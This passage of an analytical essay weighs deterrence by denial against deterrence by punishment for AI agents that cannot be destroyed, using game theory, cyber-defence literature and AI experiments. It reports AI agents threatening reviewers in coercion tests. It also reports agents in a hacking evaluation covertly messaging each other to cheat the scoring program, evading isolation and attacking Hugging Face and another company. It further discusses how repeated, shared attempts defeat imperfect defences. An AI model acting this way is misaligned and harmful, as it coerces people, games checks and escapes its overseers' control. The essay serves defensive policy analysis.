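| Deception | 35.5 | 31.2 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Persuasion | 17.7 | 18.9 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Coercion | 15.0 | 5.7 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Coercion had the smallest effect on approvals by either measure. The effect ranged from nothing detectable in the data protection reviews to about 30 points in the other two settings when agents attempted it. The two measures differ largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95 percent of its runs.

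Even 15 points is probably too high. The effect of attempting coercion is 9.5 points in another estimate that avoids comparing different selections of runs, and Smith and colleagues think the true figure may be nearer 6. Some of the extra approvals may also have come from extra chances, because the coercing agent could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended with the reviewer's first decision.

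It's also unclear whether the threats caused the approvals. Almost all the approvals that followed a threat came at the reviewer's first reply or after the other agent had also argued its case. Reviewers that mentioned the threats in their approval messages never gave them as a reason for approving. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never threatened anyone in these settings, yet it won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which threatened in 98 percent of its coercion runs. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have won the approvals. The arguments may instead have let reviewers give in to the threats without appearing to.

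Reviewers that refused were more open about the threat. When they rejected a submission after being threatened, they named the coercion in 80 percent of cases, and in 77 percent they said it had not affected their decision. This closely resembles a policy of ignoring threats, although it may only reflect training to apply the rules they were given.

Threats had a larger effect on the choice of a meeting time. The coercing agent got its preferred time in 53.5 percent of runs, compared with 2.7 percent when it negotiated fairly. But 44.7 percent of the negotiations ended with no meeting at all, which was bad for both sides. Most of these failures involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. The meeting negotiations allowed fewer turns than the others, so fewer might have failed with a higher limit.

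All of these threats were compellence, meant to make an agent approve a document or accept a time. The target also had little to lose, since a bad performance record doesn't take servers, money or months of work from a reviewer that exists for eight turns. An agent with a thousand copies and large assets might take threats more seriously, or it might have better ways to resist them. The results still suggest that an AI agent that is easy to deceive won't necessarily be as easy to frighten.

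How an agent responds may also depend on whether it sees a message as a threat or an offer. Which one it is depends on what the agent would otherwise have had. "Stay out of the hospital and we will rent you servers" is an offer to an agent that has no lease, but it may be a threat to end the lease of an agent that already has one. Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming study by Karbing, Torr and Hammond, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, which examines how models reason about threats and offers but not how well they can use them.

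### Simulated nuclear crises

The imaginary stakes were much higher in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would do, which could be different. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

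Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, and after 18 percent of those that reached the use of tactical nuclear weapons. When the models de-escalated, they became less aggressive, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

These figures again measure compellence more than deterrence, because they cover what happened after a nuclear-level move. If nuclear weapons deterred a model from starting a confrontation, the figures would not include that success. The models were also playing a role in a game that somebody had to win, and they had no real cities to lose.

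A reputation for restraint can undermine a threat. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and then showed it. Its opponents believed it and took advantage, and it lost all four of these games despite having the larger nuclear arsenal. An AI agent could likewise come to expect restraint from institutions that let small breaches pass.

Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of preventing it. The main evidence is a game between two copies of Claude that found each other highly credible. They used nuclear weapons on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2, which were just as credible to each other, played for 40 turns, and two copies of Gemini, which had little credibility with each other, used nuclear weapons on turn 1. With only one game for each pairing, credibility could speed up conflict, prevent it,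 or have no effect.

Accidents made the signals harder to read. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. This happened in 86 percent of the games. Opponents of an agent with many copies could likewise be unable to tell when one copy had done something the rest hadn't planned.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. Schelling pointed out that compellence needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can put off complying for ever. But if an agent expects to lose everything when the time runs out, it may also use the deadline to decide when to attack.

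## What counts as denial, and where it overlaps with punishment

Denial is attractive against opponents that are hard to frighten, because blocking a theft keeps the money from an agent even if it ignores every threat. But writers use the term "denial" for measures as different as passwords, backups, export controls and air raids, which don't all work in the same way.

A measure denies an act to the extent that it stops the agent from getting or keeping what it would gain from the act. In the deterrence condition, the measure lowers *p*, the chance of success, or takes back part of *b*, the gain. It deters by denial only if the agent foresees this and refrains from the act.

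### Denial, defence and disabling

Defence limits the defender's damage, whether or not it influences anyone, while denial limits the opponent's gain. A good lock does both, but some measures do only one. Insurance on a stolen phone covers most of the owner's loss but leaves the thief with a working phone. If the phone instead locks itself permanently, the thief has little worth selling, but an uninsured owner still has to buy another.

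Whether backups count as denial depends on the agent's aim. If an agent scrambles a hospital's records and demands a ransom, good backups protect the patients and make the ransom hard to collect. If the agent copies the records to sell them, backups do not make the sale any harder.

Disabling an opponent reduces its ability to do harmless things as well as harmful ones. For example, an agent that loses its servers can no longer raid a bank or do anyone's accounts. Scholars disagree about whether disabling counts as denial. *The Sources of Military Doctrine* distinguishes three aims: offensive doctrines disarm an enemy, defensive doctrines deny it its objective, and deterrent doctrines punish it. Zilincik and Sweijs count disarming as a form of denial, which they call capability elimination. Their examples include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon used to sabotage Iranian nuclear facilities, and Allied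 commando raids on the heavy water plants that supplied the Nazi nuclear programme.

It is better to keep disabling separate for an agent that cannot be destroyed, because the effects last only until the agent recovers. A military parallel is the Israeli approach to Hamas known as "mowing the grass", which Zilincik and Sweijs describe as wearing an enemy down repeatedly without expecting to end the conflict. Disabling can still lead to deterrence by denial for a while. An agent with only ten copies left may decide that it can't break into a bank, and wait until it has a thousand again.

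### Four ways to deny an agent its gain

Zilincik and Sweijs sort denial by when it takes effect, from before the adversary has the means to attack to after it has done its damage. Measures against an AI agent can be sorted the same way.

Restricting access to computing power comes earliest, and it blocks gains that need many copies or long computations, such as a large expansion of the agent's workforce. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that sellers of advanced AI chips should need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. A chip could also determine its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks, and disable itself if it was in the wrong country.

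These proposals are mainly meant to keep chips away from terrorists and hostile states. The location check would not stop an agent that rents a chip or breaks into one remotely, because the chip stays where it is. Cloud companies' checks on their customers would be more useful against renting, and ordinary computer security would be more useful against break-ins. Neither would stop an agent whose model is small enough to run on home computers it already controls.

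Secured systems block gains that depend on getting in, such as stolen data or control of a machine. The protection can be at the target itself or on the way to it. For example, a hospital can separate its networks so that an agent in the email server has no route to the drug pumps. Hendrycks and colleagues are pessimistic about this kind of defence for power grids and water systems. Some of the software in this infrastructure goes years without repairs, because the system can't stop running or the developer has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one weakness that the defenders missed, and an agent may be able to keep trying until it finds one.

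Reversible transactions block gains that the agent has to hold for a while. In the earlier example, a theft worth 100 has an even chance of success and costs 5 to attempt. If the bank reverses 92 percent of the thefts that succeed, the agent has only a 4 percent chance of keeping the money. Its expected gain is 4, less than the 5 it costs to try, so it doesn't. If the bank reverses only 80 percent, the expected gain is 10 and the agent goes ahead.

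Speed matters as much as the percentage. If the agent spends the money on computing time within an hour and the bank reverses the payment the next day, the agent has already had the benefit, so the reversal doesn't deny it anything. The bank recovers its money and the cloud company is left unpaid.

Quick restoration blocks gains that come from the damage itself or from the pressure it puts on the victim. An agent that wants to halt a rival's factory for a month gains little if the factory reopens by evening. Restoration doesn't help with secrets. If an agent copies a password file, the owner can change the passwords, but if it copies a design, nobody can erase that design from every copy of the agent. The owner therefore has to protect secrets before the agent reaches them.

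### Whether raising the cost is also denial

One objection to the distinction between denial and punishment is that there is no real difference between them. An aggressor wants to achieve its objective with acceptable losses, so any force that raises the losses above that level denies the aggressor what it wanted, even if the force could never have blocked the attack.

Common definitions of denial invite this objection. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, defines denial as convincing an adversary that an attack won't succeed "at anything approaching an acceptable cost", which makes cost part of what counts as success. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research organisation, complains that distinctions like the one between denial and punishment have often confused as much as they have clarified.

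Suppose an agent is certain to succeed in stealing 100, and a court is certain to fine it 120. By this reasoning, the agent wanted 100 at a cost below 100, so the fine denies the agent its objective by making that impossible. The fine does deter as well as a barrier would, but the deterrence condition already allows for this, since taking 60 off the expected gain has the same effect on the agent's choice as adding 60 to the expected punishment.

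But the difference reappears if the agent attempts the theft anyway. After the fine, it has the 100 and owes 120, so it is 100 richer if the court fails to collect. If a transfer limit had stopped the theft, the agent would have neither the money nor the debt.

The objection is stronger when the defence itself inflicts losses on the attacker. Zilincik and Sweijs describe how India posted troops in mountainous terrain on its border with China, so that any advance would mean a battle of attrition. China attacked anyway in September 1967, failed to make inroads and withdrew. The troops stopped the advance partly by inflicting losses, and nobody could sensibly divide those losses into denial and punishment.

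A simpler example is a website that makes every visitor's computer solve a puzzle before the site responds. An agent that solves the puzzle always gets in, so the puzzle doesn't lower its chance of success, and it imposes no loss afterward. It only raises *a*, the burden of trying. The puzzle falls between denial and punishment, so calling it either one would be arbitrary, but the two are still different.

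Denial and punishment also differ in what a defender needs. To block a theft, a bank needs a control that works on the targeted account at the moment of the attack. To punish the theft, the bank can act later and somewhere else, but it has to know which agent was responsible. For the threat of punishment to deter, the agent also has to believe that the bank will still choose to act once the money is gone. Zilincik and Sweijs add that a state can demonstrate its defences in an exercise more easily than it can demonstrate its willingness to punish.

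Denial, like punishment, deters only if the opponent finds it credible. Wirtz (2018), in *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?*, calls conventional threats "contestable" because battles are hard to predict and an opponent may doubt that the defender can win. This doubt is about the defender's strength, whereas doubts about punishment are often about the defender's will.

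Reversals and restoration are a harder case for the reply, because they happen after the act and someone usually has to choose them. But a bank has an obvious reason to take its money back, so an agent has little reason to doubt that it will. Punishment can also happen without a later choice, as when software automatically closes an agent's accounts after a breach. Denial therefore typically requires capability at the point of attack, and punishment typically requires a later choice that the agent believes will be made, but neither requirement is part of the definition. The two differ in whether the agent ends up without the gain or with some other loss.

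### Jail and seized computing power

Schelling gives the example of jail, which can restrain criminals or frighten them. Legal scholars call the restraint incapacitation, and Shavell, of Harvard Law School, lists it as a function of sanctions separate from deterrence. It also differs from denial as defined here. A burglar in a cell can't burgle anyone, but he may still have the stolen jewels hidden somewhere, and he loses that gain only if the police recover them.

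*The Diplomacy of Violence* locates the difference between brute force and coercion "as often in the intent as in the instrument". One test of intent is whether a government would still imprison a burglar if nobody ever heard about it. Secret imprisonment restrains him just as well, but it can't deter other burglars. Restraint works less well on an agent with many copies, because the copies that remain free keep working.

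Brute force also has limits when the jailer needs the prisoner's help. Schelling mentions "come-along" holds, which threaten a man with pain or injury but give relief as long as he cooperates, so that he walks to jail himself. Similarly, nobody can seize a hidden copy without finding it, but an agent under enough pressure might reveal where it is.

Seizing an agent's computing power can disable it, deny it a gain and punish it. Suppose an agent breaks into a university's network and starts running copies of itself on the university's chips. It launched the attack from servers it rents, and it also controls chips elsewhere that had no part in the attack.

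| What people seize | Purpose | When | Depends on the break-in? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The university's own chips | Recover them | Soon after the break-in | Yes | Denial |
| The rented servers | Stop the attack | During the attack | Yes | Brute force that also disables the agent |
| The chips with no part in the attack | Carry out a warning | A month later | Yes | Punishment |
| Any chips the agent has | Weaken the agent | At any time | No | Disabling only |

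Timing alone doesn't distinguish denial from punishment, since recovering stolen chips comes after the act, as punishment does. Timing does help separate stopping an attack from deterring one. *Justification of Deterrent Violence* (Farrell, 2022) distinguishes direct self-defence, which stops an attack already under way, from deterrent violence, which uses intimidation to prevent an attack from starting.

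One act can still serve several purposes. *Defense and Desert* (Ferzan, 2018) discusses a victim who punches a knife attacker in the face, making him stumble back and drop the knife. The punch is clearly self-defence, and Ferzan quotes the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff's view that an act can be "both punitive and defensive".

A seizure that combines denial and punishment can deter an agent when neither would alone. Suppose the university's chips would give the agent 500 copy-days of work, and the break-in itself takes no work. The authorities are certain to recover the chips after the agent has had 200 copy-days from them, and to shut down 100 of its other copies for four days. The agent would gain 200 copy-days and lose 400, so it refrains. If the authorities only recovered the chips, it would gain 200 and lose nothing. If they only shut down the other copies, it would gain 500 and lose 400.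 In both cases it would break in.

The agent can estimate what it would lose if people seized its chips without knowing why they would do it, but knowing their purpose helps it predict when they will stop. A university that wants its chips back will stop once it has them, and a court will stop when the penalty is complete. A government that only wants to keep the agent weak has no reason to stop while the agent is recovering. These seizures may keep the agent from acting, but they don't give it a reason to behave, because it will lose the chips whether or not it behaves.

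### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States could also use sabotage to deter one another from building dangerous AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that sought dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. The rivals would have reason to act whether or not the state could control what it built. An uncontrolled superintelligence (an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would endanger everyone, and a controlled one could let its owner dominate the other states.

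The proposed attacks escalate in steps. States would begin with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often. They would then turn to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then to physical attacks, and finally to broader hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues model MAIM on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War, but the two work differently. Nuclear retaliation is punishment. Schelling writes that a hundred million deaths, however terrible, would be useless in stopping a Soviet attack. Sabotaging an AI project would deny the state what it was trying to get. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore classes it as deterrence by denial.

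MIRI says that the broader hostilities cross into deterrence by punishment. A state that lost its ports in such an attack would lose something it had before the project began, and would lose it even if the project succeeded. An attack on a data centre could both deny and punish if the building housed ordinary AI services as well as the dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to allow inspections, partly so that rivals can tell ordinary services from dangerous projects. MIRI points out that a state might have to threaten broader attacks to make a rival accept inspections, which would be compellence.

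MIRI also doubts that sabotage would be effective enough to work as denial. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to a version saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In a small sample of tabletop crisis exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed the projects, but MIRI's analyst had not seen it stop them.

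A year's delay could deny a state everything it hoped to gain if only the first state to build superintelligence can dominate the others. The delay denies much less if the prize will still be available a year later. If both sides sabotage each other, neither necessarily falls behind. MIRI concludes that a threat strong enough to outweigh such large stakes would probably need the broader attacks, which carry a higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. It would prefer states to intervene much earlier, when a rival is making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, because those activities are easier to monitor.

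Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is sceptical of MAIM too. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025) that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a rival's project seemed about to endanger their survival, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into a system of deterrence. They may be right about what states will threaten, but that doesn't show that sabotage would do more than delay a project.

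MAIM is supposed to deter governments. In MIRI's analysis, the United States and China each deter the other, and the AI under development makes none of the relevant choices. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss AI agents on the loose separately, and warn that after the release of one powerful system "there may be no wrestling back control". MAIM might discourage a government from building an agent that cannot be destroyed. But once the agent had spread beyond its builder's data centres, sabotaging the project would not remove the other copies, and that government might no longer control them.

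## Whether denial deters an agent that can keep trying

Strategists tend to turn to denial when punishment looks unreliable. Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, describes such a turn in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). Nuclear strategists had paid little attention to denial because an effective defence against a nuclear attack was so hard to build. Early writers on cyberattacks emphasised it because a government often couldn't tell whom to punish, while a barrier works just as well against an unknown attacker. In 2010 the American deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, said that deterrence would have to rest more on denying attackers any benefit than on retaliation.

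An AI agent that nobody can destroy, and that may recover quickly from smaller losses, also seems to call for a shift from punishment to denial. Barriers may well provide most of people's protection from such an agent, but they wouldn't necessarily persuade it to stop trying.

### Free attempts

If nobody can punish the agent, *q·h* is zero and the deterrence condition becomes *p·b* < *a*. Take a prize worth 1,000 and a defence that stops 99 attempts in 100. Each attempt is worth 10 on average, so the agent is deterred only if it has to give up more than 10 to make one. If it gives up only 1 per attempt, the defence has to stop more than 999 in 1,000, and if it gives up nothing, the defence has to stop every attempt.

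The imperfect defence still stops 99 attempts in 100, but it doesn't deter the agent from trying. Something similar already happens at the Pentagon, which, according to Nye, reports more than 10 million attempted intrusions every day, most of them trivial. Its defences evidently haven't convinced whoever is behind those attempts that trying is pointless. At that rate, a method that worked once in a billion attempts would succeed about every hundred days.

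Patrick Swan, reviewing the book *Deterrence by Denial: Theory and Practice*, reports its editors' view that defences needn't be perfect, only good enough to convince a challenger that an attack will fail or be very costly. This is true of a burglar, who has one body and limited time, but not of an agent that loses nothing by failing. The editors add that a highly motivated challenger may attack even when failure is likely, so strategists often link denial to punishment. Strong motivation corresponds to a large *b* in the deterrence condition. If the prize were worth a million instead of a thousand, an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success would have to cost more than 10,000 to deter the agent.

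### What repetition does

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, *p* = 0.01 | Same, *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A bank that stops 99 percent of break-in attempts will probably let through at least one of an agent's 300 attempts. If the bank improves its defences to stop 99.9 percent, the agent needs about 3,000 attempts for the same chance of success, which an agent with 1,000 copies can make in an afternoon.

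Being able to keep trying doesn't change whether the agent should start, though. The condition is the same as for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the agent needs 100 attempts on average. If each costs 5, it expects to spend 500 on a prize worth 1,000, so it goes ahead. If each costs 12, it expects to spend 1,200, so it never starts. Persistence instead changes the outcome for the defender once deterrence has failed.

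The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an idea of how large *p* can be. In April 2026 the institute had Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, attack a simulated company network. A full takeover required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

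At a success rate of 30 percent, ten independent attempts would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. That rate is estimated from only three successes in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 7 percent, which would give ten attempts only about an even chance. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes an update from May in which a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 attempts out of 10. At that rate, three attempts would have a 94 percent chance of at least one success.

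The simulated network was easier to attack than most real targets. The AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview initial access, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. For deterrence, the missing penalty matters as much as the missing defenders, because the test measured what a model can do when failure has almost no consequences.

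### Why attempts are not independent

Some attempts fail for a reason that will also defeat every later attempt. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a bank's software contains a flaw the agent knows how to use. The agent's chance of success is still 1 percent after 1,000 attempts, because the first copy will get in if the flaw is there and every copy will fail if it isn't. A missing skill has the same effect. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed the institute's other simulation, an industrial control system, because it kept getting stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first. More attempts might not have helped, but the May version, a better model, completed that simulation 3 times in 10.

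The agent usually won't know which kind of target it faces, but each failure makes it more confident that the target is impregnable. Suppose it starts out thinking the target is equally likely to be impregnable or to give each attempt a 2 percent chance of success, so *p* is 0.01 for the first attempt. If the prize is worth 1,000 and an attempt costs 5, the agent should give up after 55 failures. If attempts are free, it should never give up, because its estimate of *p* keeps falling but never reaches zero.

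*Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) describes cumulative deterrence, a strategy that relies on this kind of learning. A state defeats an armed group repeatedly over a long conflict, until the group no longer expects to succeed. The arithmetic suggests two limits when the opponent is an AI agent. Expecting to fail changes the agent's behaviour only if a failed attempt leaves it worse off. The agent may also break in before it has failed often enough to give up. In the example, it had a 67 percent chance of doing so if the target was vulnerable.

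Defenders also learn, since a failed attempt may show them a weakness they can repair. Suppose the agent's chance of success on each attempt, *p*, starts at 0.01 and each failure lets defenders cut it by a tenth. Even if the agent keeps trying forever, it has only about a 10 percent chance of ever succeeding. If each failure cuts *p* by only a hundredth, that chance is about 63 percent. Repairs can also deter the agent from trying again, because *p* eventually falls so low that even a small cost outweighs the expected gain. With a prize of 1,000 and a cost of 5 per attempt, this takes seven failures if each one cuts *p* by a tenth.

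But repairs take time, and an agent with many copies can attack too quickly for defenders to make any. If 300 copies attack within the same minute, they will have made all their attempts before anyone reads the first alert. However, copies that attack all at once can't learn from one another's failures.

### Learning across copies

Copies that learn from one another can make *p* rise with each attempt. If each of 1,000 copies has a 1 percent chance of finding a way in and they share nothing, about ten will get in. If they share what they find, one discovery lets them all in.

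METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks in July 2026. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat the program that scored their work.

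The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. One agent found a weakness in the site, another reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds dropped other projects to use it. By that afternoon roughly 700 agents were taking part, most of which had discovered nothing themselves.

METR also found that some agents tested cheats so that the others would learn the result, even though testing could ruin the tester's own chance of passing. Some agents looked for volunteers that had little of their computing budget left. If one copy loses 5 units of value in an attempt that teaches the others something worth 5, the group as a whole loses nothing. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own results and were giving up little, so the episode doesn't show that agents will sacrifice something they value highly.

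Despite what they learned, the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program during the period METR examined. METR couldn't tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction. It also had to rely on AI agents, which made mistakes, to read most of the records.

Deterrence by denial worked briefly in this case. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they didn't rely on this shortcut because they believed the scoring program would check how they had got each answer. OpenAI had apparently never switched on such a check, so the shortcut would have worked. The agents' mistaken belief was enough to deter them, which fits the point that *p* is the agent's own estimate. But instead of going back to honest work, they spent days looking for a way round the check, and attacked another company in the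 hope of finding clues about it. Deterring an agent from one method can leave it free to put the same effort into something worse.

### What failure can cost

Denial can deter a persistent agent only if the agent loses something when it fails. The most obvious loss is computing time. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the simulated network (a token is a short piece of text, and the number of tokens is a rough measure of how much computing a model has used). At a success rate of 30 percent, one success would take at most about 330 million tokens on average. At 60 percent, with the same limit per attempt, it would take half as many. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* shows newer models getting further through the attack on the same number of tokens. Defenders can try to make attacks more laborious, but the computing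 needed for a success falls with each new model.

Computing time is worth only what the agent could otherwise earn with it. Suppose an attempt occupies one copy for five days. If that copy could otherwise earn 3 a day, the attempt costs 15. That is more than the expected gain of 10 from a 1 percent chance of 1,000, so the agent is deterred. If the copy would otherwise sit idle, the attempt costs nothing. An agent with plenty of profitable, lawful work is therefore easier to deter by denial, which is a further argument for the trade that Salib and Goldstein propose. Having more copies probably makes an agent harder to deter, because it will give its best work to the first copies, and the thousandth may have nothing better to do than make an attempt.

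An agent can also make better use of its time by attacking easier targets. Swan compares denial to locking a car, which makes thieves more likely to move on to an easier one. The locked car is safer, but the thief hasn't given up stealing. If defences improved at every target at once, the agent would have no easier target to move to, so it would give up less by continuing to attack the same one, although each attempt would also be less likely to succeed.

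An attempt can also expose the agent's methods. Nye points out that the victim of an anonymous attack can publish the attacker's code, so that others can repair the flaw it used. The attacker loses more from this if nobody else knew about the flaw. Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of winning 1,000 from a closely watched bank, and the flaw it would use is worth 500 to it against other targets. If every failure leads to publication, the agent expects to gain 300 and lose 350, so it saves the flaw for a less closely watched target.

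Publication hurts the agent only if people make the repairs. Attackers kept using an exploit called EternalBlue for months after it became public in April 2017. Within two months, they had built it into the WannaCry ransomware. They used it again a month later in the destructive NotPetya attack, then in a program that robbed bank customers, and in October in one that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2021) gives this as an example of a common pattern.

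Finally, an agent can lose access after a failed attempt. A cloud company may close the account behind an attack, or a website may block the address it came from. This sets the agent back less if it can easily open another account, as an agent with many copies and some money may be able to do.

Some of these losses are punishments. Computing time isn't, since the agent spends it before anyone reacts, and neither is the work it gives up. Both belong in *a*. Publishing an agent's methods is harder to classify. A bank that repairs its own software denies the agent the next attempt on that bank. If the bank also publishes the flaw so that the agent can't rob anyone else, it takes away something the agent already had. Nye classes this as a form of punishment that works even if nobody knows who the attacker was, though he adds that it could also count as disarming the attacker. As with seized servers,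 closing the account behind an attack stops the attack, while closing the agent's other accounts in response is a penalty.

So a defender who says that denial alone deters an agent may be relying on penalties without counting them. The penalties can be small, however. Let *f* be the loss that follows each failed attempt. The agent then refrains when

*p·b* < *a* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

With a prize of 1,000, free attempts and a defence that stops 99 in 100, *f* has to be just over 10. If the defence stops 999 in 1,000, *f* has to be just over 1. A very small penalty is therefore enough when the defence is strong, provided the penalty follows nearly every failure. Without any penalty, neither defence would deter the agent. The definition of punishment used so far covers losses that follow whether or not the act succeeds, so a loss that falls only on failures only partly fits it. Like punishment,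 such a loss still requires someone to notice the attempt and a way to reach the agent that made it.

### The dispute over cyber deterrence

Nye thinks denial can deter some persistent cyberattackers, because good defences use up their time and resources, and a target's ability to recover quickly can make an attack look futile. He suggests that Japan might have calculated differently in 1941 if it had understood how well the United States would recover from Pearl Harbor. Basic precautions can eliminate most attacks by unskilled users, but he expects at least some attacks by the military and intelligence agencies of major powers to get through most defences.

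In *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace*, Lonergan (2021) recommends denial over punishment as the basis for cyber deterrence, arguing that punishment, an approach borrowed from nuclear strategy, is poorly suited to it. Lonergan's version of denial focuses on operations against attackers' own networks and tools, not only on stronger defences.

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett reject both kinds of deterrence for most of what happens in cyberspace, a case they first made in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller 2017) summarises their argument that deterrence tries to avoid contact between opponents, but that contact is inevitable on connected networks. A computer on the internet is always within everyone's reach, unlike an army that stays on its own side of a border.

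In their later paper, Fischerkeller and Harknett add that states in this environment gain by taking the initiative and lose by holding back. Networks have abundant flaws, and a state can exploit many of them at scale without doing anything that would count as an armed attack. Each intrusion may gain little, but the gains accumulate. Penalties don't keep up because attackers adapt to them. The paper cites a study of nearly 200 cases of American economic sanctions, which found that the sanctions achieved their goals only 30 percent of the time and became less effective as targets learned to evade them. North Korea, under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world, reportedly made $2 billion from cyber theft between 2016 and 2019.

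Most of this evidence is about punishment. Sanctions, criminal charges and public blame raise *q·h*, and their poor record is weak evidence about barriers. The argument from constant contact does count against denial, because it implies that *a* is close to zero. An attacker that is always connected, always looking and already has its staff and tools needs almost no extra resources for one more attempt. If that is right, denial fails as deterrence for the reason already given, but it still works as defence. Fischerkeller and Harknett include defence in their own proposal, which is that states should keep finding and closing weaknesses before opponents use them, and keep exploiting their opponents' weaknesses.

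Both sides therefore want governments to disrupt attackers' operations, but they disagree about whether the attackers will eventually hold back as a result. In C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017), Harknett says that deterrence is measured by the absence of action, while cyberspace is a place of constant action. That is a strict standard, since locks and police deter some burglars even though burglaries happen every day. Nye makes the same comparison with crime, which governments try to deter only imperfectly. A better measure would be how many attacks deterrence prevented, but nobody can count those, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

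In *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?*, Lonergan and Montgomery (2022) reply that constant offensive manoeuvring is also insufficient, because it doesn't address the whole range of attackers. They think deterrence can work in cyberspace under certain conditions. But they write about states and groups acting for them, and accept that an independent group, such as a terrorist organisation, is harder to deter. An AI agent that has escaped human control would be more like an independent group.

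### Where AI agents resemble hackers

The argument from constant contact applies to an AI agent at least as well as to a state. The agent is on the same networks, it can search them continuously, and defenders can't expect to eliminate it. Attempts may also be easier for the agent. Nye hopes to deter attackers by using up their time, which works partly because skilled hackers are scarce. An agent can copy its best hacker, so its scarce resource is computing power. A defence that relies on exhausting human patience may therefore do little, but one that forces the agent to use more computing power on each attempt still raises *a*.

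The record of cyberattacks is a poorer guide to whether a single agent could be deterred. The 10 million daily attempts on the Pentagon come from many separate attackers. If a defence persuaded half of them to stop, the logs would still show many attempts from the rest, and new attackers could join. An agent with 1,000 copies makes one decision for all of them, so if it concluded that a target wasn't worth the effort, every copy would leave it alone.

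Nye also describes entanglement, a form of restraint that exists when a successful attack would harm the attacker too. It needs neither a barrier nor a threat. For example, China would damage its own economy if it blacked out the American power grid. An agent whose copies run on that grid would shut down part of itself. This restraint is reliable only while the attacker depends on the target, and an agent with spare copies on another continent would be less restrained.

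Although attackers never stop probing, no state had launched a cyberattack on the United States on the scale of an armed attack when Fischerkeller and Harknett wrote in 2021. They think states hold back because the victim could respond with every means it has, including military force, rather than because its defences are good. Denial in cyberspace has thus had the easier task of dealing with theft, spying and disruption, while the threat of punishment has deterred the worst attacks. The most worrying difference with an AI agent is that people may have no comparable threat to make against it. Their barriers would then have to stop the worst attacks as well, and the agent could keep attempting them.

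## How denial and punishment compare

A deterrer with a fixed budget has to choose between denial and punishment, at least in part. A bank that hires investigators to trace stolen money can't spend their salaries on better locks. The best split depends on how much an extra dollar spent on denial or on punishment would change the agent's decision.

In the numerical model in Snyder's 1961 book, *Deterrence and Defense*, the defender must choose either denial or punishment. This rules out combining them, which can succeed when neither would alone. In the example that introduced the deterrence condition, a weak defence and a weak threat together deterred the agent. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao 2019) lets the defender divide a budget between the two in any proportion.

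### Nakao's model

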